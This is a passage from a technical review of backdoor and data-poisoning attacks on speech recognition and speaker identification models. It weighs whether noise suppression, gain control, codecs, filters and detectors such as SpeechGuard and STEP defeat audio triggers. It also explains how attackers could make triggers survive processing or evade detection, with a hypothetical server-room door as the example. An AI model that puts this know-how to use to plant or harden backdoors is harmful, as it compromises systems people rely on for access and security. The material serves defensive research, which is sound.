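A second stage looks for speech that ended up in the wrong track and adds it back. The network was trained on Mandarin speech mixed with files from MUSAN, a public collection of speech, music and noise.

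The attacks poisoned 1% of the training data for a classifier with ten labels. The full defence first cleaned the audio with the network, then removed suspicious neurons from the classifier and trained it further. After this, the attack success rate was 1.43% for added noise but much higher for two triggers built into the speech. The one that raises the pitch and hides a short, high-pitched sound in the loudest part of the recording had a success rate of 22.57%. The other, which converts the speech into a different voice, had a rate of 26.86%. The abstract gives a figure below 1.5% in connection with these two attacks, but the detailed results support it only for added noise.

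Masks should produce results in this order. A network trained to preserve speech is unlikely to undo a change of pitch or voice, and a short sound under the loudest syllable is hard to separate from that syllable. *Towards Robust Speech Models* likewise attributes the weaker results to the use of pitch and timbre. The false activation rate can't explain the difference, because benign accuracy stayed above 99%.

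In a further test, the triggers were an aeroplane, a bird, a train and a buzzer. The attack mixed each sound with the speech as

triggered clip = 0.8 · speech + 0.2 · trigger,

which by calculation puts the trigger 12 decibels below the speech if both recordings were equally loud. After the full defence, attack success was below 3% for all four and zero for the buzzer. The classifier also gave the correct answer for more than 90% of the triggered clips, and for 98% of those with birdsong, so the speech was still usable.

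These figures overstate what noise suppression would do to a trigger in an ordinary front end, because the defence also removed neurons from the model. Removing neurons without cleaning the audio first worked less well, which suggests that the mask contributed. But the combined rates don't show how often a trigger would still activate the backdoor if the mask were applied and the model were left unchanged.

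There is little other evidence. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), a survey, lists a similar combination of speech enhancement and pruning for speaker recognition. *GhostWord* (2026), which attacks speech recognition with simple added noise, describes triggers that resist noise suppression as future work. It also says that some systems may avoid noise suppression because it can make recognition worse. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether triggers survive the noise suppressors built into phones and calling apps.

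A neural noise suppressor can itself contain a backdoor. *Ouroboros* (2026) presents the first systematic study of such attacks and uses naturally clean speech as the trigger, so nobody has to add a sound. Using a neural suppressor to remove triggers before they reach a speech model therefore adds another model that an attacker could have poisoned.

### Which triggers count as noise?

Noise means something different for each of these tools. A voice-activity detector treats any stretch of time without speech as noise. A suppressor that tracks the background treats whatever stays constant as noise, and a neural mask does the same with whatever resembles the noise in its training data. The expectations below come from these definitions, not from measurements, and assume a detector that deletes pauses with little padding.

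| Trigger | Voice-activity detection | Suppressor that tracks steady sound | Neural mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint steady tone | Removed in pauses, kept under speech | Reduced in pauses, kept under loud speech | Probably reduced if the training noise contained similar tones |
| Click between words | Removed | Mostly kept | Probably reduced |
| Click under a word | Kept | Kept | Partly reduced |
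| Siren or horn beside speech | Often removed, but may pass as speech | Beginning kept, long steady notes reduced | Probably reduced |
| Short inserted silence | Depends on the settings | Kept | Kept |
| Phase filter | Kept during speech | Mostly kept | Uncertain, since a complex mask can alter phase |
| Change of speed | Rhythm within words kept, pauses lost | Kept | Kept |
| Speaker's own voice | Kept | Kept | Mostly kept |

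Voice-activity detection and noise suppression remove or reduce a faint tone in the pauses, where a model could detect it most easily. Using both should therefore seriously hinder faint added triggers but only slightly hinder triggers made from the speech itself.

A noise suppressor that sets pauses to exactly zero could imitate Ye and colleagues' silence trigger, as codec padding and packet repair can.

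### Automatic gain control

Automatic gain control continuously turns quiet passages up and loud ones down. It can therefore flatten a trigger that relies on rising and falling volume, such as the one used by Cai and colleagues, which loudness normalisation leaves intact.

A simple gain control measures the level in decibels, smooths it over a time τ, and subtracts the smoothed level from the current one. Slow changes cancel and fast ones pass. For a volume that swings f times per second, the share of the swing that remains is

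2πfτ / √(1 + (2πfτ)²).

In a three-second clip, the trigger of Cai and colleagues swings by 16.5 decibels once per second. By this formula, a gain control that adapts over one second leaves 16.3 decibels, nearly all of the swing, while one that adapts over a tenth of a second leaves about 8.8 decibels.

The trigger should also survive better in short commands than in long sentences, because it always has three cycles per recording, and longer recordings make each cycle slower. In a 12-second recording, each cycle takes four seconds. The slower gain control then leaves about 13.9 decibels, and the faster one leaves only 2.6.

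Cai and colleagues did not test gain control, but they varied the depth of the swing. At full depth, the trigger succeeded on 94.8% to 96.6% of LibriSpeech clips, depending on the model. With amplitudes between 0.3 and 1.0, a calculated swing of 10.5 decibels, it still succeeded on 83.2% to 88.8%, so a model can evidently learn a shallower swing. But they probably trained a separate model for each depth, in which case the result doesn't show that a model trained on the full swing would recognise a flattened one.

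Gain control can also make other triggers stronger. If it turns up the volume during pauses, it amplifies any faint tone there along with the background, and can partly undo earlier noise suppression. A loud click lowers the gain, which takes time to recover, so the next syllables are quieter and the click affects more of the recording than it would without gain control.

Where gain control sits in the chain also affects the detector. Bartolini and colleagues found that quieter input lowered Silero's scores for sounds other than speech. Gain control before the detector would amplify quiet recordings and could let more of those sounds pass. Some voice agents also have a volume threshold. Pipecat, a framework for building such agents, by default requires a volume of at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 before it counts a sound as speech. A trigger too quiet to pass that threshold might pass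 after gain control amplifies it.

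## Does it matter whether the training data was processed too?

Most tests of triggers against filters, codecs and detectors process only the test clips, so they don't show how a model trained on processed files would respond.

### Four combinations

Let x be a clip, T the operation that adds the trigger, P the processing of the training files and Q the processing of the live input. In training, the model learns whatever consistently separates the poisoned clips P(T(x)) from ordinary clips P(x). When the attacker uses the trigger, the model receives Q(T(x)). The backdoor works if P leaves a consistent difference between clips with and without the trigger, and Q produces a similar difference.

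| Where the processing happens | What the model learns | How the backdoor can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The original trigger | Not through processing |
| Training files only | What is left of the trigger | Nothing is left to learn, or the original trigger looks too different |
| Live input only | The original trigger | The processed trigger is too weak or looks too different |
| Both, in the same way | What is left of the trigger | Nothing is left to learn |

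*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), a study of image models, found that backdoors are sensitive to differences between the trigger in training and the trigger in use. The closest result for speech is from Krčo and colleagues, who tested voice anonymisation and found that anonymised speech rarely activated the backdoor unless the training data also contained anonymised clips.

A mismatch doesn't always break a trigger, though. Yun and colleagues mixed their siren into the training clips digitally, at random positions, without imitating a loudspeaker or a room. The siren still worked when they played it aloud. A loud siren stays recognisable after playback, and the random positions probably helped the model learn it under varied conditions.

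Chen and colleagues applied the 3,800-hertz filter that disabled several triggers only to the live input. By calculation, this sixth-order Butterworth filter weakens sound at 4,000 hertz by only about 5 decibels and leaves most of the speech range intact. The pitch and style triggers also change sound in that range, so a model trained on filtered files might have learned them from what remained. Their low success rates may therefore not apply if the victim also filters the training data.

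### A dataset stored as Opus files

Suppose the attacker at the server-room door uses a faint 7,000-hertz tone, and the company stores its training recordings as low-bitrate Opus files. Opus may replace the tone with a hiss of the same total energy, spread over about five rows of the mel table. The energies below are invented and describe those five rows during a pause.

| Recording | Energy in each row | Logarithm of the energy |
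|---|---|---|
| No trigger, with or without Opus | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Tone, uncompressed | 1, 1, 101, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 2.0, 0, 0 |
| Tone, after Opus | 21, 21, 21, 21, 21 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 |

Opus has destroyed the tone, but only the poisoned files contain the hiss, so the model learns to associate the hiss with the site manager. If someone later sends the tone in a voice message that uses Opus at the same bitrate, the model receives the same hiss and the door opens.

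If the recording arrives as an uncompressed file instead, one row rises by 2.0 and the other four stay at zero. The average rise is 0.4, less than a third of what the model learned, so the backdoor may not activate. A model trained on uncompressed files has the opposite problem with compressed input, because it learned a narrow peak and receives a hiss. Researchers who compressed only the live input could conclude that Opus defeats this trigger, even though the backdoor would still work at a company that compresses both its training data and its live input.

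A message in the same format as the training files may still not match them. Opus might preserve the tone at a higher bitrate, so a high-bitrate message would not match the low-bitrate files a model was trained on. The damage also has to be consistent for the model to learn a common pattern from it. A loud vowel can hide a faint tone so thoroughly that rounding alters the tone differently each time.

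### What dataset builders do to speech

Dataset builders often compress, resample, cut and filter speech before anyone trains on it. LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection that Xiong and colleagues used, contains about 1,000 hours of speech. Its builders took volunteers' MP3 recordings, converted them to 16,000 samples per second and cut them at pauses into segments of up to about 35 seconds. They released the segments as FLAC files. FLAC compression is lossless, but it can't restore the detail that MP3 compression had already removed.

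When researchers download LibriSpeech and add a trigger, the speech has therefore already been through MP3 compression but the trigger has not. If an attacker had uploaded an audiobook that already contained the trigger, the trigger would have gone through MP3 compression, resampling and cutting too.

The builders also aligned the recordings with the text of the books automatically and dropped passages where the two differed. A check like this would probably reject a clip with a planted transcript, because the words wouldn't match the audio, but it would not catch a false speaker name.

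Common Voice, a collection started by Mozilla, publishes volunteers' recordings of sentences as MP3 files. Other volunteers listen to the clips and vote on whether they match the text. They might notice a car horn or a planted transcript, but they would probably miss a faint tone.

Dataset builders who cut long recordings with voice-activity detection may delete triggers that play in pauses, so it matters whether the attacker adds the trigger before or after that step. Bartolini and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a finished dataset, so the poisoned files go through only the victim's processing, not the builder's.

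### Image triggers that compression erased

Matched processing doesn't help if too little of the trigger remains, as Li and colleagues showed in their image study. They compressed both poisoned and ordinary images, and appear to have compressed their test images too. The table shows attack success after compression for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

| Trigger | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 |
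|---|---|---|
| Small changes at selected frequencies (FTrojan) | 12.53% | 10.71% |
| Slightly coarser colours (BppAttack) | 44.17% | 13.07% |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 77.58% | 16.74% |

All three attacks had high success rates without compression. With compression, the warping trigger still worked fairly well in one network but not in the other, even though the dataset and codec were the same. Whether a model learns a damaged trigger can therefore depend on the model as well as the damage.

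The study also includes a test that processed only the training data. The attacker controlled the encoder and used it to create the trigger, a checkerboard pattern of higher and lower compression quality. Attack success was 100% without further processing. Applying a mild blur to all the training images lowered it to 93.87%, and a stronger blur lowered it to 80.73%. In a separate test, attack success was 98.72% with a mild blur on the test images alone.

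A trigger designed for one codec can also fail with another. Li and colleagues took an attack that leaves all labels correct and redesigned its trigger to withstand one codec. Attack success with that codec rose from 23.54% to 67.53%, but the same trigger reached only 11.07% with a different codec. An audio trigger designed for MP3 might likewise fail after Opus, though nobody appears to have tested this.

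### Planting what the microphone will record

An attacker who knows how the live channel changes a trigger can put the changed version into the training data. Zheng and colleagues did this for ultrasound in their 2023 attack, the Silent Manipulator. According to Bartolini and colleagues, the triggers in the training files match the sound a microphone picks up when someone plays the attacker's chosen signals on an ultrasonic carrier, and are not themselves ultrasonic.

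Such a trigger should fit into ordinary speech files at 16,000 samples per second, unlike the 21,000-hertz tone that Koffas and colleagues planted. This is a prediction from signal theory, not a reported result.

The approach has two likely weaknesses. Microphones distort sound differently, so a planted trigger that matches one may match another poorly. And although people near the microphone may hear nothing during the attack, the trigger in the training files is in the audible range, so someone checking the data could notice it.

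MASTERKEY is still the most direct evidence in speech that matching the training data to the channel helps. It did worse over the phone when the training data did not include simulated phone distortion.

### Training on processed copies

Instead of matching one channel, an attacker can train on copies processed in several ways. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, did this with images. They trained on each triggered image x and compressed versions x′ of it, and minimised

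total loss = L(x) + L(x′) + 0.1 · D(x, x′),

where L is the classification error and D measures how differently the network represents the two images internally. The last term pushes the network to treat both versions as the same thing. This requires control of the training, so an attacker who only publishes poisoned files can't use the full method.

The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 after JPEG compression of the test images.

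| Trigger | Ordinary backdoor | Trained on compressed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise pattern | 6.63% | 98.77% |
| The word "TEST" | 85.58% | 99.39% |
| Pattern computed from the network | 54.73% | 99.68% |

The visible word mostly survived compression even without compressed copies in the training data, while the noise pattern survived only when they were included. With only 300 compressed triggered images alongside 1,000 uncompressed ones, the noise pattern succeeded 74.98% of the time after JPEG. Training with JPEG alone also helped the trigger survive two other formats, with success rates of 67.9% for JPEG 2000 and 72.4% for WebP.

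These results may also have arisen because the network learned to treat compression itself as a trigger. Xue and colleagues compressed the triggered training images but not the ordinary ones, so in their training data compression predicted the target label as reliably as the trigger did. They could have tested this by compressing test images without the trigger and counting how many the network gave the target label, but they report accuracy only for uncompressed clean images.

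Victims often train on altered copies too, a practice called data augmentation, to make their models more robust. *GhostWord* tested this on Lithuanian speech recognition models by randomly applying noise, echo, speed changes and masking of parts of the spectrogram to already poisoned training clips. Attack success fell slightly, but the models still learned the trigger. The test did not include codecs or telephone filters.

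Augmentation teaches a model to rely on whatever stays the same across altered copies of a recording, so it could make a backdoor more robust if the trigger survives every alteration. But an alteration that removes the trigger leaves a copy with a false label and no trigger, which weakens the association between the two. The effect of augmentation should therefore depend on how often the alterations remove the trigger.

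Losing some of the poisoned copies matters most when the attacker has planted few of them. In Chen and colleagues' test, the watermark trigger succeeded about 95% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned, but only about 50% of the time with 0.5% poisoned. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) found an even steeper change in an image model trained with JPEG augmentation. Attack success was 2.86% with 0.2% of the data poisoned and 78.90% with 0.4%.

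Random augmentation usually weakens a backdoor less than these numbers suggest. Training software often applies a new random alteration each time it uses a clip. If these alterations remove the trigger half the time, every poisoned clip still contains it in about half of its uses, instead of half of the clips losing it permanently.

Andronic and colleagues have already done part of a suitable experiment for speech codecs. They trained speech recognition models on uncompressed audio and on MP3 at 128, 64 and 24 kilobits per second to see whether the networks adapt to compression, but they planted no triggers. Repeating this with poisoned data and testing each model on all four kinds of audio would give 16 combinations of training and test audio. The results would show how much of a trigger's failure comes from the compression and how much from the mismatch between training and test audio.

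### When compression is the trigger

Huang and colleagues' Compression-based Backdoor Attack (CBA) uses compression to create the trigger. It makes a different trigger for each recording through fusion and repeated optimisation, and they report that it is effective and robust.

If a trigger is based on compression, ordinary users who send compressed audio could set off the backdoor by accident. For example, a model that has learned only to associate traces of MP3 with the site manager could respond to any employee who sends an MP3. Suppose 30% of ordinary recordings arrive as MP3 and the model responds to half of them. The false activation rate would be 15%, which the company would probably notice. A trigger made separately for each recording might avoid this if the model learns something more specific than the general traces of a codec.

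Compressing all the training files causes a different problem for the attacker, because ordinary clips then contain the same kind of traces as the poisoned ones and the traces no longer predict the label. Li and colleagues tested this with two image attacks that rely on compression traces. One, from *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression* by Duan, Hua and colleagues, is also abbreviated CBA but is unrelated to the audio attack. When poisoned and ordinary images went through the same compression, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 27.10% for that attack and 23.20% for the other. The first figure doesn't measure the attack as Duan and colleagues designed it, because Li and colleagues replaced its joint training of compression and classifier with a fixed JPEG step.

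A model can learn to respond to compression even without an attacker. If all the site manager's training recordings came from a phone app that uses Opus and everyone else's came from a studio microphone, traces of Opus would predict the site manager's name. The door might then open for other employees who use the app. Storing every speaker's recordings in the same format wouldn't fix this, because the traces of Opus would remain in the site manager's files. The company would need recordings of several speakers from both sources.

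## Can front-end processing serve as a defence?

Front-end processing is a defence only if someone chose it because it removes triggers and tested that it does. A telephone line disables a 21,000-hertz trigger, but nobody designed it to do that. A company that replaced its phone line with an app and a model that both use 48,000 samples per second would lose this protection, perhaps without knowing it was there.

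In *Devil in the Room*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind *Bloodroot*, found accidental protection when they played older triggers through a loudspeaker to six speech models. A 21,000-hertz pulse and a 1,000-hertz tone both lost much of their attack success. The researchers attribute this to distortion on the way to the model and to most such models using only frequencies below 8,000 hertz. That limit explains why the pulse failed, but the tone is well within the range, so playback in the room must have weakened it.

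To serve as a defence, a front-end processing step must reduce attack success while preserving benign accuracy. A low-pass filter at 8,000 hertz does this against an ultrasonic trigger if the model takes 16,000 samples per second, because such a model never used the higher frequencies. Triggers that share their frequencies with speech are much harder to remove.

### Simple filters against four triggers from 2024

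Four papers from 2024 introduced new triggers and tried ordinary audio processing against them.

Chen and colleagues' attack, TrojanRoom, uses the echo of one particular room as the trigger. The attacker only has to speak there, because the room adds the echo:

triggered speech = h ∗ x,

where x is the speech, h lists the delay and strength of every reflection, and ∗ (convolution) adds up the delayed copies. With simulated echoes of the room in 10% of the training data, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on spoken commands and more than 97% on speaker identification.

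*EmoBack* (Schoof, Conti and colleagues, 2024) uses the speaker's emotional tone, such as sadness, to make a model name the wrong person. *FlowMur* computes a short burst of noise on a substitute model and adds it 30 decibels below the speech. *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2024) computes a pattern quieter than the background noise in a room.

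In the table, quantisation means rounding each sample to one of a smaller set of values, and a median filter replaces each sample with the middle value among its neighbours.

| Trigger | Processing of the test clips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Room echo | Band-pass filter, narrowed in steps to 500–3,000 hertz | Attack success stayed above 75% for commands and 99% for speakers |
| Room echo | Resampling from 16,000 to as few as 2,000 samples per second and back | Attack success and benign accuracy fell together |
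| Room echo | Quantisation from 16 bits to as few as 4 | Attack success and benign accuracy fell together |
| Room echo | Rebuilding the audio from 100 to 20 mel bands | Attack success fell to 73.25% for commands and barely changed for speakers |
| Emotion | Quantisation with growing steps | Both rates fell for neutral speech; for sad speech, accuracy fell but attack success stayed high |
| Emotion | Median filter of growing length | Accuracy fell, attack success fell less |
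| Emotion | Resampling to as few as 4,000 samples per second and back | Accuracy fell, attack success sometimes rose |
| Optimised noise | Deleting a growing share of the samples | Attack success and benign accuracy fell together |
| Inaudible pattern | Quantisation from 16 to 8 bits | Attack success 98.94% → 98.07%, accuracy 96.95% → 96.14% |
| Inaudible pattern | Median filter over 3 to 9 samples | Attack success 96.75–98.94%, accuracy 95.72–97.07% |

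No row passes the test. These are historical results from small classifiers that chose among at most a few hundred commands or speakers, and none of the four papers tried its filters on a model that transcribes speech.

The band-pass result for room echo follows from the mathematics of filters. A band-pass filter g is also a convolution, and convolutions can change places:

g ∗ (h ∗ x) = h ∗ (g ∗ x).

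Filtering the triggered speech therefore gives the same signal as adding the room's echo to filtered speech. The echo stays intact at every frequency the filter keeps. No fixed filter can remove it unless the filter's designer knows h.

Rebuilding audio from mel bands is also a weak defence, because the phase and fine frequency detail it removes are discarded anyway by a model that takes mel features as input. If the rebuild uses about as many bands as the model does, the model should receive nearly the same features as before. With 20 bands the features are coarser, but an echo also makes each sound die away more slowly, and that slower decay survives.

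One of Chen and colleagues' filters, an echo canceller, came close to working as a defence. It uses a clean copy of the speech to estimate the echoes in the recording, then corrects for them. When ordinary users spoke close to the microphone and the attacker spoke from farther away, the canceller greatly reduced attack success while benign accuracy held steady. When both spoke from a distance, benign accuracy fell too. The larger problem is that the canceller needs a clean copy, and a live system has no echo-free version of what the attacker just said.

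### Three tests that were weaker than they look

Schoof and colleagues write their resampling step as a formula: keep every second sample, then put zeros where the others were. This is the same as

output(n) = ½ · x(n) + ½ · (−1)ⁿ · x(n).

The first term is the complete original recording at half its amplitude. The second is a mirror image in which a tone of f hertz appears at 8,000 − f. If Schoof and colleagues' code follows the formula, it removes no frequencies and only adds false ones. At 4,000 samples per second, the original remains at a quarter of its amplitude, mixed with shifted copies. This could explain why accuracy and attack success recovered at that rate in some tests. Schoof and colleagues suspect that the exact 4-to-1 ratio preserved some features. A resampler with a proper low-pass filter might give different results.

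Attack success may also have risen because the model was defaulting to the target's name. Two of the paper's three data sets have ten speakers each, and the strongest attacks falsely labelled 10% of the training clips with the target's name. In those two data sets, this works out to about 19% of the clips labelled with the target's name and about 9% with each other name. A model that could no longer distinguish voices would tend to answer with the target's name, and the paper gives no false activation rate that would rule this out.

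The filter in *FlowMur* deletes a chosen share of the samples. If the deletions are evenly spread and the software plays the remaining samples at the original rate, removing 20% shortens a one-second word to 0.8 seconds and raises every frequency by 25%, so it isn't surprising that the filter degraded speech as well as the trigger. The optimised noise withstood the filter better than the whistles the paper used for comparison.

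Zhang and colleagues used settings at the other extreme. Their recordings had 48,000 samples per second, so their nine-sample median filter spanned 0.19 milliseconds, less than one cycle of a 5,000-hertz tone. Such a filter removes isolated spikes but leaves most speech unchanged, and the nearly unchanged accuracy suggests that it did little to the recordings. The experiment is a fair test of mild settings, but longer windows might have done more to the trigger.

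*FlowMur* also proposes stronger cleaning with a neural vocoder, a network trained to generate natural speech from features such as a spectrogram. Because of that training, the vocoder might turn a meaningless burst of noise into ordinary speech. The paper did not test this, and it warns that whistles or birdsong could survive and that the vocoder itself could contain a backdoor.

### SpeechGuard cleans only what it suspects

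Cleaning every recording reduces accuracy on all of them. SpeechGuard, which Xin and Lv presented in 2024 and posted online in July 2026, picks out suspicious clips and cleans only those.

To detect them, it mixes the incoming clip with 100 other recordings, each 10 decibels quieter than the clip, and passes all the mixtures to the model. An ordinary word gets varying answers as the background changes. A clip with a robust trigger keeps getting the target. SpeechGuard measures the variation by the average entropy of the answers,

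H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂ yₙᵢ,

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives label i for mixture n. The entropy is zero if the model is always certain. Clips below a threshold count as suspicious, and the defender sets the threshold from 1,000 clean clips.

With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean clips, the detector missed at most 1.5% of triggered clips on a convolutional network and between 2.9% and 16.1% on a recurrent network. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean clips lowered the highest miss rate to 10%.

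The second stage is a time-frequency mask, which sets parts of the spectrogram to zero. A small network learns to produce it from 100 clips that the detector has caught. The target for each cell is

M = 1 if speech energy exceeds trigger energy, otherwise 0.

The table gives results for two data sets and two models. The paper's "ultrasonic" pulse was at 6,000 hertz, which people can hear and which fits easily into a 16,000-sample recording. Before cleaning, the attack success rate was about 98% or more in every case.

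| Trigger | Attack success after cleaning | Correct answers on cleaned triggered clips | Accuracy lost when clean clips go through the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.8–2.9% | 61–87% | 14–36 points |
| Environmental sound, such as a whistle | 0.4–6.5% | 86–93% | 6–11 points |
| 6,000-hertz pulse | 1.1–9.4% | 91–95% | 1–9 points |

Random noise covers the whole spectrogram, so the mask has to remove much of the speech with it.

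Xin and Lv measured the two stages separately. A calculation for one case, the environmental sound on the recurrent network with command words, shows what they could achieve together. At 5% false alarms, the detector misses 6.5% of triggered clips, nearly all of which succeed, and 1.49% of the cleaned ones still succeed:

0.065 × 0.997 + 0.935 × 0.0149 ≈ 0.079.

Attack success would fall from 99.7% to about 8%. Only one clean clip in twenty goes through the mask, so the 7.8-point loss averages about 0.4 points across all clean clips. This would pass the test, assuming that flagged clips respond to cleaning like the rest.

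The binary mask worked better than a soft mask that only weakened the trigger. The soft mask kept more of the speech, but the backdoored models still responded to what remained of the trigger. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary noise suppression is enough, since its Wiener gain is built from the same ratio as the soft mask, speech energy divided by total energy.

To train SpeechGuard's mask, however, the defender needs triggered clips and clean counterparts, typically recordings of the same word, so someone has to know what the triggered clips actually contain. The defender also has to catch a hundred clips with the same trigger before SpeechGuard can clean anything. The method assumes that trigger and speech occupy mostly separate parts of the spectrogram, which is false when the trigger is a sad voice or a room's echo.

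### STEP uses distortion as a probe

A filter that is useless for cleaning recordings can still reveal a trigger. The system can answer from the original recording and use a distorted copy only to check whether the answer changes, so the distortion itself does not reduce accuracy. STEP, which Wang and colleagues published in March 2026, is based on this idea.

STEP compares two kinds of change. The first mixes the clip with another person's speech:

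mixture = α · clip + (1 − α) · other speech.

STEP's first treatment uses three values of α, with five random partners for each. Ordinary answers should often change under this treatment, so an answer that stays the same is suspicious. The second treatment applies 11 mild distortions, including noise, added echo, echo removal, resampling, low-pass filtering and changes of speed. Here a changed answer is suspicious, because ordinary answers should mostly stay the same.

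Two detectors, trained only on clean clips, learn how often answers normally change under each treatment. A filter that harms ordinary speech badly therefore doesn't make every clip look suspicious, though it also provides little information. STEP then combines the two scores:

score = (1 − β) · distortion score + β · mixing score, with β = (1/σ²_mix) / (1/σ²_mix + 1/σ²_dist).

Each σ² is the variance of a detector's scores on clean clips, so the detector with the lower variance gets more weight. The method needs only the model's final label, whereas SpeechGuard needs probabilities.

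Across seven attacks on a speaker model, the detector's equal error rate averaged 4.54%. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of triggered clips it misses equals the share of clean clips it wrongly flags. The table shows why both treatments matter. SpeechGuard builds on STRIP, an older mixing detector.

| Trigger | STRIP | STEP, mixing only | STEP, distortions only | STEP, both |
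|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 0.77% | 0.94% | 17.47% | 0.51% |
| Emotion | 29.67% | 45.30% | 6.60% | 6.78% |
| Room echo | 30.19% | 43.91% | 6.56% | 7.53% |

Mixing exposes a fixed-tone trigger because the tone dominates the mixtures. It detects emotion and room-echo triggers only about as well as guessing, which would give a 50% error rate. Mild distortions expose both of these triggers, and adding the mixing score to the distortion score made detection slightly worse.

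The room echo result need not contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that their trigger withstood filtering, because STEP also adds the echo of another room and tries to remove existing echo, which changes h itself. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a backdoor trained for one room worked much less often with the echo of a dissimilar room, and rearranging the furniture also reduced its success considerably.

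If one request in 1,000 carries a trigger, a detector with an equal error rate of 4.54% would, by calculation, raise about 48 false alarms for each attack it catches. That is too many for a system to lock out every flagged caller, but it could ask them to repeat themselves or show a badge. STEP also needs 26 extra runs of the model per clip, although a server can process them as one batch.

### What if the attacker knows the pipeline?

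An attacker who knows which of the filters above a system uses can choose a trigger that survives them. This is hard to prevent in speaker identification, because the front end has to preserve the voice, and triggers based on emotion or a particular way of speaking are preserved with it. The defender has more options in speech recognition, which needs only the words, so a front end could in principle remove the character of the voice. Krčo and colleagues' anonymisation test gives some support for this approach, although the backdoor recovered once the training data contained anonymised speech.

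The attacker doesn't need exact knowledge either. Zhang and colleagues tested their poisoning attack in two offices and a flat, playing 200 triggered commands at each of several distances. Adding simulated echoes to the attack's training data raised the success rate from 41.0–49.5% to 80.5–90.5%. The echoes came from a general simulator, not measurements of those rooms. *FlowMur* prepared its trigger with 100 recordings of background noise, which raised attack success by about 8 percentage points in one test at one metre.

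Detectors have the same problem. When Schoof and colleagues tested the audio version of STRIP on emotional triggers, one of its two error rates remained high even when they let the other reach 25% or 50%. STRIP also failed to separate triggered from ordinary clips in *FlowMur* and in Zhang and colleagues' tests. *FlowMur* suggests that its own trigger escaped detection because it is faint and varies in position, so other speech easily covers it.

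Wang and colleagues argue that STEP would be harder to evade. In their view, a trigger that withstands distortion has to pervade the signal, and a pervasive trigger tends to dominate mixtures, which the other half of STEP is designed to detect. They have not tested this and call it an open problem. The argument has a gap, because ordinary speech withstands mild distortion without dominating mixtures, so a trigger that behaves like ordinary speech would look normal to both halves. One person's voice may be such a trigger, since noise and echo hardly affected the backdoor in two of the three models Krčo and colleagues tested. STEP has not been tried on voice triggers, and would first need a way to compare whole transcripts instead of single labels.

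### Combining steps, varying them and retraining

A defender can chain several processing steps so that a trigger has to survive all of them, but the losses in accuracy also add up. Four steps that each preserve 97% of correct answers would leave about 89% if their errors were independent. Chen and colleagues, Schoof and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all tested their filters one at a time, so they provide no evidence about chains. Xin and Lv, and Wang and colleagues, tested a combination that should lose less accuracy, because most of its steps only help to decide whether a clip is suspicious.

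Another reply is to choose the step at random for each request, so that the attacker can't prepare for a particular one. If the system picks step k with probability pₖ and the trigger survives it with probability Sₖ, an attempt succeeds with probability

S = Σₖ pₖ · Sₖ,

and at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − S)ⁿ. Suppose a system has four equally likely steps and the trigger survives only one. A single attempt then works 25% of the time, but by calculation five attempts work 76% of the time. Randomness needs a limit on attempts. If the door locks after two failures, the attacker's chance is 44%.

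Running all four steps and opening the door only if the answers agree would stop this trigger every time, but it would also turn away more employees. If each step were 95% accurate and their errors were independent, all four would be right for only 81% of ordinary clips.

Neither approach helps against a trigger that survives every step. Zhang and colleagues trained their echo-based attack on many simulated rooms, which prepared it for real rooms that nobody had measured. An attacker could similarly train on a variety of codecs and filters. None of the four attack papers tested a front end that picks its steps at random, nor did Xin and Lv or Wang and colleagues. STEP picks its mixing partners at random but uses a fixed list of distortions.

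Retraining the model on processed audio can reduce the loss of accuracy. The two speaker models that fell to about 10% accuracy after resampling in Xiong and colleagues' tests were trained on full-band speech, and training them on speech sampled at 8 kHz would probably recover much of the loss. A defender could then use harsher processing. But if the training files are still poisoned, the trigger gets the same processing in training as in use, so retraining could restore the backdoor along with the accuracy.

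Retraining on recordings the defender knows to be clean avoids this, but it may not erase a backdoor already in the weights. Chen and colleagues removed rarely active neurons from their backdoored models and trained them further on clean data for 30 rounds. Both accuracy and attack success stayed high until hardly any neurons remained. Krčo and colleagues, however, nearly eliminated a backdoor in Whisper by training it further on ordinary speech. Neither group processed the audio first. A direct test would retrain one copy of a poisoned model on clean processed speech and another on poisoned processed speech, then measure all three rates on processed clips. The four attack papers and the papers on SpeechGuard and STEP do not report such a test.
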